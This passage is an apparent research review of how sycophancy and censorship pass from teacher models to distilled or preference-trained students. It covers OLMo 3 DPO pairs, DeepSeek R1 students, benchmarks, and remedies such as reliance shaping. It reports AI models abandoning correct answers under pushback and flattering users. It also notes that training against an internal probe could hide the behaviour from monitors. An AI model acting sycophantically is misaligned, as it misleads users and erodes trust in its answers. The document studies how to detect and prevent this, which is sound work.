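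The published tables include each teacher's MMLU accuracy, which allows a rough test. Across the 16 pairs, the accuracy gap between the two teachers accounts for about 80% of the variation in the students' flip rates, slightly more than the log-ratio does. Together they account for about 85%. In the ten pairs without Qwen3-0.6B, the accuracy gap accounts for 41% and the log-ratio for 18%. The samples are small, each result comes from a single training run, and the pairs share teachers, so the comparison doesn't establish which explanation is right, but the data fit a capability explanation at least as well as the other.

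Some individual pairs are more informative, because the two explanations make different predictions for them.

| Chosen writer over rejected writer | Teachers' flip rates | Teachers' MMLU accuracy | Student's flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 55.9% / 71.6% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 71.6% / 55.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 76.2% / 67.2% | 24.5% |
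| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 67.2% / 76.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 3B over 1B | 26.3% / 24.2% | 58.2% / 37.7% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 8B over 3B | 44.9% / 26.3% | 63.8% / 58.2% | 13.8% |

The OLMo 2 pairs support Blank and colleagues. The smaller model is less accurate but changes its answers more often, and the student became more sycophantic when that model wrote the chosen responses. When the more accurate model wrote them, the student's sycophancy stayed at its starting level, although the accuracy gap was nearly 16 points.

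The Qwen3 and Llama pairs suggest the opposite. Qwen3-14B flips slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring the 14B model's responses doubled the student's flip rate, and reversing the labels halved it. With the two smaller Llama models, which have almost the same flip rate but very different accuracy, the student's flip rate rose by more than 9 points. It hardly changed with the 8B and 3B models, which have similar accuracy but different flip rates.

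Capability probably matters, but it isn't the whole explanation. Research on reasoning models makes it plausible that such a contrast has broad effects. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to prefer a stronger writer's maths solutions over a weaker writer's. As they made the chosen writer stronger, the student's maths scores barely changed, but its science and coding scores rose steadily. It even improved slightly at maths when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. The student evidently learned something general about how the better writer works and applied it to problems unlike those in the training data.

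The students in Blank and colleagues' experiments gained little knowledge. In the original Qwen3 pair, the student's MMLU accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.7%. If the students learned anything from their stronger teacher, it was a way of responding to users.

A cleaner experiment would use two writers that are equally accurate but differ in flip rate. Blank and colleagues paired writers within families to limit other differences, but flip rate and accuracy often rise together within a family. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B would be a suitable pair from different families. An even better design would have one model write both responses, with an instruction to yield to social pressure only for the chosen ones. In Blank and colleagues' tests on the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint, such an instruction raised the flip rate by 16 points and left accuracy on the first answer unchanged. If a student trained on these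 responses still became more sycophantic, that would count against the capability explanation.

Measuring the correction rate would also help, though this can't be done with Blank and colleagues' questions. If students trained on the Qwen3 pairs only drop more correct answers after an objection, they have become more deferential. If they also fix more of their wrong answers, they have become more responsive to pushback in general.

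### Inheritance from a contrast between teachers

The rise in sycophancy that the Qwen3 pairs caused counts as inheritance because it depended on which model wrote the chosen responses. This holds even if capability explains the rise, since the student would not have changed in this way if other models had written the pairs. Whether capability explains it matters more for choosing a remedy.

This inheritance is unusual, however, because the student learns the difference between its two teachers rather than the behavior of either one. Qwen3-32B would probably have had a much smaller effect as the chosen writer if the rejected writer had been similar to it; indeed, the student trained to prefer Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-14B flipped on only 15.8% of questions. A developer therefore can't say how much sycophancy a teacher will pass on through preference pairs without knowing which model wrote the other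 response in each pair.

Lecture notes from MIT describe effects like this as amplifying tendencies the student already had, which may well be right here. The OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint already gave in to 97.5% of objections that named a wrong option, so it hardly needed to learn to capitulate. But that doesn't mean its sycophancy rose independently of the teacher. The students trained on the original and reversed labels started with the same tendencies, and whether DPO strengthened or weakened them depended on which writer's responses were labeled as chosen.

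The effect of the judged pairs may come from GPT-4.1's choices as well as from the models that wrote the responses. OLMo 3's full preference set combines these pairs with the Qwen3 pairs, so the rise with the full set from 12.5% to 31.6% probably reflects both inheritance and independent acquisition, with inheritance from the Qwen3 pairs as the larger part.

It is uncertain how far this extends. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from two training pipelines, and Blank and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds. They measured only capitulation on easy multiple-choice questions. The mathematics applies to any trait that differs between the two writers, so a student should learn to overpraise if the chosen writer does so more than the rejected one, but nobody has tested this. For stance agreement, the audit gives some reason to expect the opposite of the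 capitulation result, because the chosen responses in OLMo 3's data correct users' false claims far more often than the rejected ones do.

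## Judging released models whose training is only partly known

Blank and colleagues could trace OLMo 3's capitulation to the writers of its preference data because its developers published that data. Most developers of open models release only the weights and a report that omits much of the training. To judge where such a model's sycophancy came from, an outsider needs to know which model wrote its training text, which checkpoint it started from and whether preference training followed. The outsider also needs scores on the same test for the student, its starting checkpoint and the version of the teacher that wrote the data.

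The six models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 are a useful case. They are old, but DeepSeek documented them better than most developers document theirs, and several groups have tested them for political censorship, another of R1's traits.

### What DeepSeek's documents establish

DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on about 800,000 samples, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on R1, lists the starting point of each. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen students began from Qwen2.5-Math base models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students from ordinary Qwen2.5 base models, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama student from the Llama 3.1 base model. Only the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, began from a model already trained as an assistant, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The paper lists that model under "Base Model"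 too, so the heading means only a starting point.

Another company's description of a released model can give the wrong starting point. NVIDIA's page for the 8B student lists Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, while DeepSeek's model card lists Llama3.1-8B-Base. DeepSeek trained the model, so its account is more reliable. If NVIDIA's were right, Meta's preference training could be a source of the student's sycophancy.

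The paper describes two to three epochs (passes through the data) of SFT for the students and no later stage, and the model card also mentions only fine-tuning. The students therefore appear to have had no preference training after SFT, and the five built on base models appear never to have had any. The 70B student may still have some sycophancy from the assistant training Meta gave its starting model.

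The teacher is harder to identify. The model card describes the 800,000 samples as generated by R1, but according to the paper, most came from an earlier checkpoint. After the first of R1's two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model answer reasoning problems and kept about 600,000 correct responses. The other roughly 200,000 samples covered subjects such as writing and factual questions, and came partly from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chatbot. DeepSeek-V3 also generated some of the reasoning for these samples. DeepSeek fine-tuned both R1 and its students on this collection.

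R1 went through its second stage of reinforcement learning only after this data was generated. In the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, DeepSeek rewarded responses that a preference model scored highly. It had trained the preference model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs judged by V3. If those steps made R1 more sycophantic, the change could not have reached the students through this data. The released R1's score is therefore only a rough substitute for the teacher's. V3 may be the better substitute for the general part of the data, where most of the praise and opinions would be.

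That part is fairly small. Maths makes up 49% of the samples, code 26% and general requests 22%. Most samples have a single turn, which DeepSeek says may limit how well R1 handles longer conversations. The general samples average 1.1 turns, so at most about 15% of them, or about 27,000 samples, can have more than one turn. DeepSeek doesn't report how many of those include pushback from the user. The students probably saw few direct examples of capitulation, although the OLMo 3 results suggest that a model can learn to capitulate without them.

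### The missing sycophancy scores

The closest thing to a shared test is SYCON Bench, which counts for how many of five turns a model holds its position, so higher scores are better. Hong and colleagues used it to test R1, V3 and three of the students' starting models.

| Model | Connection to the students | Debate | Stereotypes | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Later version of the main teacher | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
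| DeepSeek-V3 | Source of some general data | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Start of the 70B student | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Start of the 14B student | Not reported | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Start of the 8B student | Not reported | 1.53 | 1.59 |

Hong and colleagues did not test the six students or the other three starting models. They did test Qwen2.5-7B, but the 7B student began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a different model. No sycophancy score for any of the students seems to have been published elsewhere, though one may exist. It is therefore unknown whether the students inherited sycophancy from DeepSeek's models.

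The table does suggest which tests would be worth running. In the debate setting, R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct have the same score, so a 70B student that also scored 4.85 could have got there with or without R1's influence. On false assumptions the two differ by 1.31 turns. A useful summary is how far the student has moved from its starting point towards its teacher:

share of the distance = (student − start) / (teacher − start)

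If the 70B student held out for 2.8 turns, the share would be 0.9 / 1.31, or about 69%. Even this would not show that R1 in particular was responsible. Hong and colleagues found that reasoning models generally hold out longer than ordinary assistants, so training on another reasoning model's text might have produced a similar score.

The 8B student offers a better comparison because Tülu 3 began from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Like that student, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had no preference training. Yang and colleagues have already scored the checkpoint and the base model on SycEval, opinion questions and ELEPHANT, so an evaluator would only have to run the same tests on DeepSeek's student. A large difference between the two students would show that the choice of SFT data affects sycophancy, but it would not isolate the effect of the teacher, because three-quarters of DeepSeek's samples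 are maths and code and Tülu 3's prompts were far more varied.

### Political censorship as a check

If the students picked up some other disposition peculiar to DeepSeek's models, we would at least know that their training text could transmit one. R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics, usually by skipping its reasoning and either refusing or reciting an official position. Three studies from 2025 looked for this behaviour in the students, and their findings appear to conflict.

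| Study | Students tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | All six | Censored 0.15 to 0.30% of prompts that R1 censors |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Refused 25 to 44% of China-sensitive prompts |
| Rager and colleagues | Llama 70B | Refused every category of China-sensitive topic tested |

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but that three other companies' models did not treat as harmful. About 97% of R1's censored replies gave a stock statement favourable to China, and the rest were refusals. R1's students hardly ever gave either kind of reply, while V3 did so on 13% of the prompts.

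In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave three of the Qwen students 1,455 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party would object to. The students refused at most 2% of harmless prompts, but far more of these sensitive ones. They also skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75% of the sensitive prompts, but on no more than about 5% of harmful or harmless ones.

The refusals are weak evidence of R1's influence. Researchers had chosen some of the prompts because an earlier Qwen assistant refused them, so these students might have refused because they were built from Qwen models. Any cautious model might refuse many of the other prompts. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of the larger of the two prompt collections that Cyberey and Evans used. The skipped reasoning is harder to explain without DeepSeek's data, because it closely matches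 R1's own behaviour and mostly occurs on political questions.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison because it tested a student and its starting model in the same way. The starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answered requests in every China-sensitive category, including Taiwan, protests and human rights. The student that DeepSeek made from it refused them all. Since the starting model didn't refuse these requests, the student must have acquired this behavior from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

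Yet this same student censored only 0.15% of the prompts used by Naseh and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the researchers set up their prompts differently. DeepSeek warns in its model card that R1 and its relatives tend to skip reasoning on some questions, and recommends adding a line break after the marker that opens the reasoning section to make them reason. Cyberey and Evans left out the line break. If Naseh and colleagues used a prompt format that included it, they would have suppressed the censorship they were looking for. In another of their experiments, forcing R1 itself to begin reasoning produced full answers to 97.86% of the questions it had censored.

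So the students' scores of 0.15 to 0.30% don't show that they failed to inherit R1's censorship. An evaluator who got such low scores with one prompt format and tested R1 with another could easily blame or clear the wrong model. The same risk applies to sycophancy tests of reasoning models, because a model that skips its reasoning may respond to pushback quite differently from one that works through the problem again.

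Naseh and colleagues also tested how much censored text is needed to pass on the behaviour. They added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning samples and fine-tuned a Qwen assistant on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the student censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its maths and science scores barely fell. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten were the same refusal. The censorship also spread to other political topics. A few dozen examples could therefore have a large effect in a small dataset, though the same number among 800,000 samples might have much less effect.

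Some of the students' replies suggest that DeepSeek's data did contain examples of this kind. When asked about Tiananmen Square, one student identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning and then refused to answer. The V3 data is a plausible source, since V3 shows a milder form of the same censorship and helped supply the general samples.

Censorship therefore passed to at least one student, and probably to several. This makes it more plausible that the students also picked up some of DeepSeek's habits of praise or agreement. But the training data may have contained direct examples of censorship and few examples of capitulation.

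Later training can also hide an inherited trait. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned a 70B model called R1-1776 to remove its censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the 8-bit version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, refused questions on 10 groups of topics that the full-precision version answered. Evaluators should test the exact file that people use, and if the trait doesn't appear, they shouldn't conclude that the teacher never passed it on.

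### Recent scores for named models

Scores for current models are easier to find, but their developers disclose less about training. In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models on FIGS. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model failed on sycophancy, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one written to encourage accuracy and warmth.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Balanced prompt |
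|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3 scored between Grok and Gemini with the ordinary prompt. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models come from Chinese developers that usually release their weights, and the others are closed. The open models in the table are not clearly more sycophantic than the closed ones, since closed models had both the best and worst scores.

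The total combines several behaviours, so two models with the same total could behave differently. On average, the models gave in to pressure without new evidence in 33% of the sycophancy conversations and gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16%.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score is probably too high. To make the test difficult, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two scenarios for each place in the benchmark, and if this model failed only one of them, they kept that one. If its failures were independent and the final test reproduced them exactly, a score of 42.3% on the selected scenarios would correspond to 1 − √(1 − 0.423), or about 24%, on unselected ones. The real bias is probably smaller, because the model's replies vary and the two scenarios in a pair had the same design. But any model with the same weaknesses would also fail more often on scenarios chosen this way, which could exaggerate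 its resemblance to DeepSeek's.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also tested how far models validate users who describe personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4 scored low to moderate, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored in the middle or higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the highest. Many models validated users more in personal conflicts than in workplace ones.

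Gemini and GLM models do badly on both tests, but Grok has the lowest score on FIGS and a middling to high score on the other test. The two studies used different versions of Grok, so the difference could come from either the model or the test.

The same models can rank differently for sycophancy when the user's wording changes. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 short tests on 11 frontier models. Each test replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and compared the result with a copy without that line. Some lines asserted the opposite answer, and others only challenged the model's. The models' ranking on one kind of line was almost unrelated to their ranking on the other. On questions with a correct answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without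 showing any work.

A shared benchmark doesn't remove all of these problems. *SycEval* has been useful for comparing checkpoints, but *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies two confounds in its own prompt templates. If such a confound affects the teacher and student differently, it could create or hide a resemblance between them.

### When benchmarks disagree about the teacher

Conclusions about inherited sycophancy can depend heavily on the benchmark, as R1's results show. On SYCON Bench in 2025, R1 had the best score of 17 models for challenging false assumptions and was close to the best at resisting stereotypes. But R1-0528, its May 2025 update, did badly on Spiral-Bench, another test from that year. In Spiral-Bench, a suggestible simulated user talks at length to the model, which is scored for flattery and encouragement of delusions.

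Spiral-Bench and SYCON Bench each cover only some forms of sycophancy. A model can defend an assigned side in a debate and still encourage a user's grandiose theory. If a student of R1 turns out to be sycophantic, it would therefore be premature to conclude from the Spiral-Bench result alone that it inherited the sycophancy from R1, or from SYCON Bench alone that the sycophancy came from its starting model.

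The results also come from two versions of R1. The May update might have made the model more sycophantic, but without scores for both versions on both tests, we can't separate that effect from the difference between the tests. The May version can't have affected the six students, because DeepSeek released them in January. A claim that students inherited a behaviour from their teacher should therefore specify the behaviour, the test and the version of the teacher.

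### Why similar scores don't identify a teacher

Which models were distilled from which has become a political question. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had, in talks that July, defended distillation as a standard technique.

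Sycophancy scores could not show whether such an accusation is true. In the test of personal and workplace conflicts, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored in the same range as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, and GLM 5.1 in the same range as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten models fell into a few ranges, so some Chinese and American models were likely to share one whatever their training data.

A match between a student and its suspected teacher is stronger evidence when unrelated models rarely match. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of scoring within 5 points of its real teacher and a 30% chance of scoring within 5 points of an unrelated assistant. If we initially think the suspected teacher is equally likely to be the real one or unrelated, a match should raise our estimate from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or only about 57%. If instead 40% of real students picked up an odd habit that only 2% of unrelated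 models had, finding that habit would raise the estimate to about 95%. The skipped reasoning on Chinese political questions is closer to the second case, but it would show only that the student was trained on text from DeepSeek's models, not that its sycophancy came from that text.

Unrelated causes, such as a change of system prompt, can easily make one model's failure rate similar to another's. In the FIGS results, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 24.9% of conversations with the balanced prompt, close to GPT-6-Astra's 27.4% with the ordinary prompt.

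A mismatch in sycophancy rates doesn't rule out a teacher either. The student trained on the Qwen3 pairs flipped far more often than both of its teachers. A student can end up less sycophantic than its teacher because its rate was very low to begin with or because later training lowered it.

If a model's scores have moved towards a teacher's on several behaviours, each measured separately, that is stronger evidence of inheritance than a similar total score. The table lists what different patterns suggest when all the scores come from the same tests and settings.

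| Observation | Origin it favours | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model is already as sycophantic as the student | Pretraining, or earlier training of the starting model | Another teacher's text might have lowered the student's score |
| The student moves from its starting point towards the teacher on several behaviours, with no later preference training | The teacher's text | Another teacher might have had the same effect |
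| Students with the same start and prompts differ in the same direction as their teachers | The teacher's text | The difference could be chance if there is only one student per teacher |
| Students of very different teachers all become more sycophantic by similar amounts | The prompts, or assistant training in general | The teachers may share an origin |
| Sycophancy rises only during preference training, with human or model judges choosing between responses | The student's own preference signal | The writers of the responses may also matter |
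| Sycophancy rises when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, and falls when the labels are reversed | The contrast between the two teachers | A difference in capability may explain the effect |
| The student has a rare habit of the teacher's, but its sycophancy stays near its starting point | The teacher for the habit, the starting model for the sycophancy | The teacher's text may have offset a change that another teacher would have caused |
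| The student and a suspected teacher have similar scores, and nobody has tested the starting model | None | Unrelated assistants often have similar scores |
| The student and a suspected teacher have different scores, and later training is unknown | None | The student may have amplified or lost what it inherited |
| The resemblance disappears with another test, prompt format or version of the teacher | None until someone repeats the comparison under matched conditions | The original resemblance may have come from the test setup |

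## Keeping a teacher's sycophancy out of a student

Attempts to filter sycophancy out of teacher-written data have mostly failed, so the early choices matter most. A developer should start with the teachers, before generating any text.

### Testing the candidate teachers

A test of capitulation can already distinguish between candidate teachers. In the test by Blank and colleagues, Qwen3-14B gave up correct answers less than half as often as Qwen3-32B after a bare objection, and slightly less often when the user named a wrong option. Choosing Qwen3-14B as the teacher would mean giving up about 3 points of accuracy on MMLU. Testing a model with both kinds of objection takes 17,000 short exchanges, which is far less work than writing a training set.

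These figures don't measure praise or agreement with opinions, which need their own tests. FIGS uses 500 longer conversations per candidate, and its judge lists the rules broken in each one, so a developer can count disproportionate praise or blame separately from yielding to pressure.

A teacher can also score low on sycophancy because it rarely changes its answer, whatever the source of the suggestion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how models respond to the same suggestion from a user and from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus was also far less likely to follow the source described as reliable, even when it should have changed its answer (27% against 98%). A student of Opus might learn to resist good evidence along with bad.

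The developer can also try to improve a teacher with a system prompt, then leave the prompt out of the training data so that the student learns to behave that way without it. Pulipaka and colleagues cut sycophancy failures by roughly half or more in all four models they prompted to be both accurate and warm. But they tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, and they didn't train students on the replies. Some prompts do almost nothing. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, its flip rate went from 7.9% to 7.3%. The developer should test each teacher with the exact prompt that will generate the data.

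### Choosing who writes the preference pairs

For preference data, the difference in sycophancy between the two writers matters more than how sycophantic either one is. Blank and colleagues recommend writers with similar levels of sycophancy, and suggest that a judge choosing from a large pool of models can achieve this in practice.

Suppose a developer is considering four pairs for a student that starts, like the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint, with a flip rate of 12.5% and an MMLU score of 56.3%. Qwen3-32B has a flip rate of 13.6% and Qwen3-14B has one of 5.3%, so the log-ratio for Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-14B is ln(13.6 / 5.3), or 0.94. Blank and colleagues trained a student on each of these pairs, so we can check the prediction against the result.

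| Chosen writer over rejected writer | Log-ratio | Student's flip rate | Student's MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 3.12 | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 15.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | 24.5% | 57.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 7B | −0.54 | 11.9% | 57.6% |

The log-ratio correctly identifies the first pair as a bad choice and the last as a good one. The last pair gave the student nearly the same gain on MMLU without making it capitulate more. But the log-ratio fails on the third pair, whose writers have the closest flip rates of the four, because the student's flip rate still almost doubled. The log-ratio is therefore useful for ruling out bad pairs, but a trial run is needed to show that a pair is safe.

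The trial has to be fairly large, because 10,000 examples from the original Qwen3 pair raised the flip rate by less than 2 points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

Reversing the labels of a bad pair does too much damage to the student. The student trained to prefer Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B almost never changed its answer after a bare objection, but its MMLU score fell to 27.9%, partly because many of its answers contained no readable answer letter.

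A judge with a large pool costs more than two fixed writers and doesn't always lower the flip rate. Judged pairs lowered it for Tülu 3 but raised it for OLMo 3.

Careful pairing also doesn't help much when the user proposes a wrong answer, so the developer needs another fix for that case. The student in the OLMo 2 pair still gave in 96.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as before.

### Adding mistaken users and pushback

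One option is to add prompts in which users state false claims, present weak work or dispute correct answers, and have the least sycophantic teacher answer them. The evidence for this comes mainly from studies of other traits. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* and the later work on political censorship, new answers to 3% to 7% of the prompts were enough to change a trait substantially. If sycophancy responds similarly, a training set of 100,000 examples would need 3,000 to 7,000 such prompts.

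That is an extrapolation, because no published experiment appears to have given two teachers the same pushback prompts and compared their students' sycophancy. The nearest work, *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), describes 5,000 examples built with Gemini 2.5 Flash for fine-tuning models that take audio as input. In three-quarters of them the feedback is misleading, and the rest train the model to use feedback to correct itself. The training loss covers only the final answer, so the student can't learn much of Gemini's manner from the replies. The examples teach the student when to change an answer, but the design uses only one teacher, so it can't show whether the choice of teacher matters.

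Factual questions with known answers make the data easy to check. The developer can start some conversations with a correct answer and others with a wrong one, add a user objection, and have the teacher write only the next reply. Only some of the objections should include an alternative answer. The developer keeps the replies that end on the right answer, whichever side the user took. Advice and feedback on creative work have no single correct answer, so those replies need a judge and some human checking.

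The set should also include cases where the user is right. If the user is always wrong, the student can do perfectly by never changing its answer.

### Corrective fine-tuning on synthetic examples

A developer can try to correct a student that is already sycophantic. Wei and colleagues used the best-known method on Google's PaLM models in 2023. They turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into claims, such as that the sentence "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and trained the model to give the correct answer either way. The answers came from the datasets' labels and a fixed template, so they could not pass on a teacher's style.

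The recipe depends on a filter that Wei and colleagues applied before training, when they asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion and removed every claim it got wrong. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn that the answer is independent of the user's opinion, and may learn to guess instead. On a test with false sums, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without the filter but was almost always right when trained with it, even when the user endorsed the false sum.

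The effect on opinion questions was modest, with agreement falling by 4.7 to 10.0 points across the models. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had passed the filter by guessing. Training took little compute, about 20 minutes on 64 chips for that model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, with 540 billion parameters.

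A newer experiment suggests that the method can work on small models. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) repeated it on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, using 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a statement of the user's opinion. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the opinion was present fell from 24% to 1%. The improvement survived a change of system prompt, and accuracy without the opinion didn't fall. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and the experiment measured stance agreement without testing how the model responds to pushback after an answer.

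Mytsyk and colleagues ran this only as a comparison for their own method, which needs no correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times and predicts how often people would answer "true". A scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum then rewards answers that are more common than predicted, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely. In theory, an answer that merely follows the user receives a lower reward on average than an honest one, if the group of answers is large enough. Their method lowered the same score on SmolLM3 from 23% to 4%.

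The truth serum used about 85 times as much computation as the synthetic data, though, and on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models the changes on this test were small or in the wrong direction. A developer with a few hundred labelled questions should probably try the synthetic data first. The truth serum makes more sense for questions without an answer key, although Mytsyk and colleagues tested sycophancy mostly on questions that had one.

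### Reliance shaping

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use a method they call reliance shaping. Unlike corrective data, which adds new examples, it keeps the preference data unchanged and alters what the student can learn from it. They tested it on OLMo 3's Qwen3 pairs, where no filter had found the source of capitulation.

The method starts by computing a direction for capitulation. In the run that Fel and colleagues document most fully, the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint answered exam questions and then faced objections. The researchers kept 4,706 conversations in which its first answer was correct. The model abandoned that answer in 2,217 of them and stuck to it in 2,489. To get the direction v, the researchers subtracted the second group's average activations at one middle layer from the first group's and scaled the result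 to length one.

During DPO, the loss depends on the preference margin m, which measures how much more the student has come to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. Let z be the activation at the chosen layer. The method estimates how much the margin depends on the capitulation direction by

reliance = (∇m · v) × (z · v)

The first factor is how fast the margin changes as the activation moves along v. The second is how far the activation already lies along v. The method squares this number, averages it over the training data and adds it to the loss:

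total loss = DPO loss + λ · average(reliance²)

Suppose an activation lies 2 units along v, and each further unit would raise the margin by 0.3. The reliance is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so with λ at 0.3 the penalty is 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108. If training reduces the slope from 0.3 to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.012. The student can still lower the DPO loss by favouring responses that are clearer or better reasoned, as long as that preference doesn't depend on v.

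Fel and colleagues recompute the direction v every ten training steps. This can matter because, in their experiments on image classifiers, when they penalised a fixed direction for the background of a picture, the model moved the same information to a different direction and could still use it. For sycophancy, however, both fixed and regularly updated directions worked.

With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model kept roughly the flip rate it had after SFT, while its average on six benchmarks rose about as much as under ordinary DPO. Filtering the data, penalising individual examples and lowering the learning rate also reduced sycophancy, but the model learned less. Several other versions of the penalty failed. The method also worked on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and at every size a short search between 0.1 and 1 was enough to find a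 suitable λ. The 32-billion-parameter result is the least certain, because ordinary DPO raised that model's sycophancy less, so there was a smaller increase to prevent.

Another experiment suggests that the change is fairly separate from the student's general ability. Fel and colleagues copied five neighbouring layers from the shaped model into the ordinary DPO model. This recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed the benchmark average by no more than 0.6 points.

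Training against an internal measurement might only hide the behaviour from whoever monitors it. The researchers therefore tested whether the original direction could still separate replies that give in from replies that hold firm. Its AUROC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly fitted linear classifier still separated the replies perfectly, so a developer who monitors the student with such a direction should refit it after training. But the test was easy, because every reply followed one of ten fixed templates, each an open concession or an open refusal.

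The method stops DPO from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the student picked up earlier, and the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint already gave in to nearly every objection that named a wrong option. The direction concerns capitulation, so there is little reason to expect the method to reduce praise. The method also requires access to the student's activations and extra computation at every step, because the penalty itself contains a gradient. A more serious problem is that Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer after a challenge, and that rate would also fall if the model had started to resist all challenges, including correct ones.

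### Overcorrection

Training a model against sycophancy often makes it less likely to accept valid corrections too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a note with supporting evidence. They then used DPO to train models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The table shows how these rates changed for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, on questions about obscure facts (PopQA) and on checking claims (EX-FEVER).

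| Training data | PopQA: gives in to pressure | PopQA: accepts evidence | EX-FEVER: gives in to pressure | EX-FEVER: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Accept evidence | −26.4 | +11.5 | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model only to resist pressure did more harm than good. Combining the two kinds of data avoided that harm, which supports including examples where the user is right. But on a set of maths problems, the combination made the same model give in 11.1 points more often. Qwen3-8B already rarely gave in, and training it to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four question sets. A developer whose student already resists pressure well may do better to skip this training.

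Supervised training has the same problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of these suggestions. Models trained with the paper's method, SMART, which uses reasoning found by search, accepted 64.8 to 79.6%. But when Mytsyk and colleagues rebuilt SMART for SmolLM3, their version lowered stance agreement only from 23% to 17%, so SMART may give up some reduction in sycophancy to keep models open to correct suggestions.

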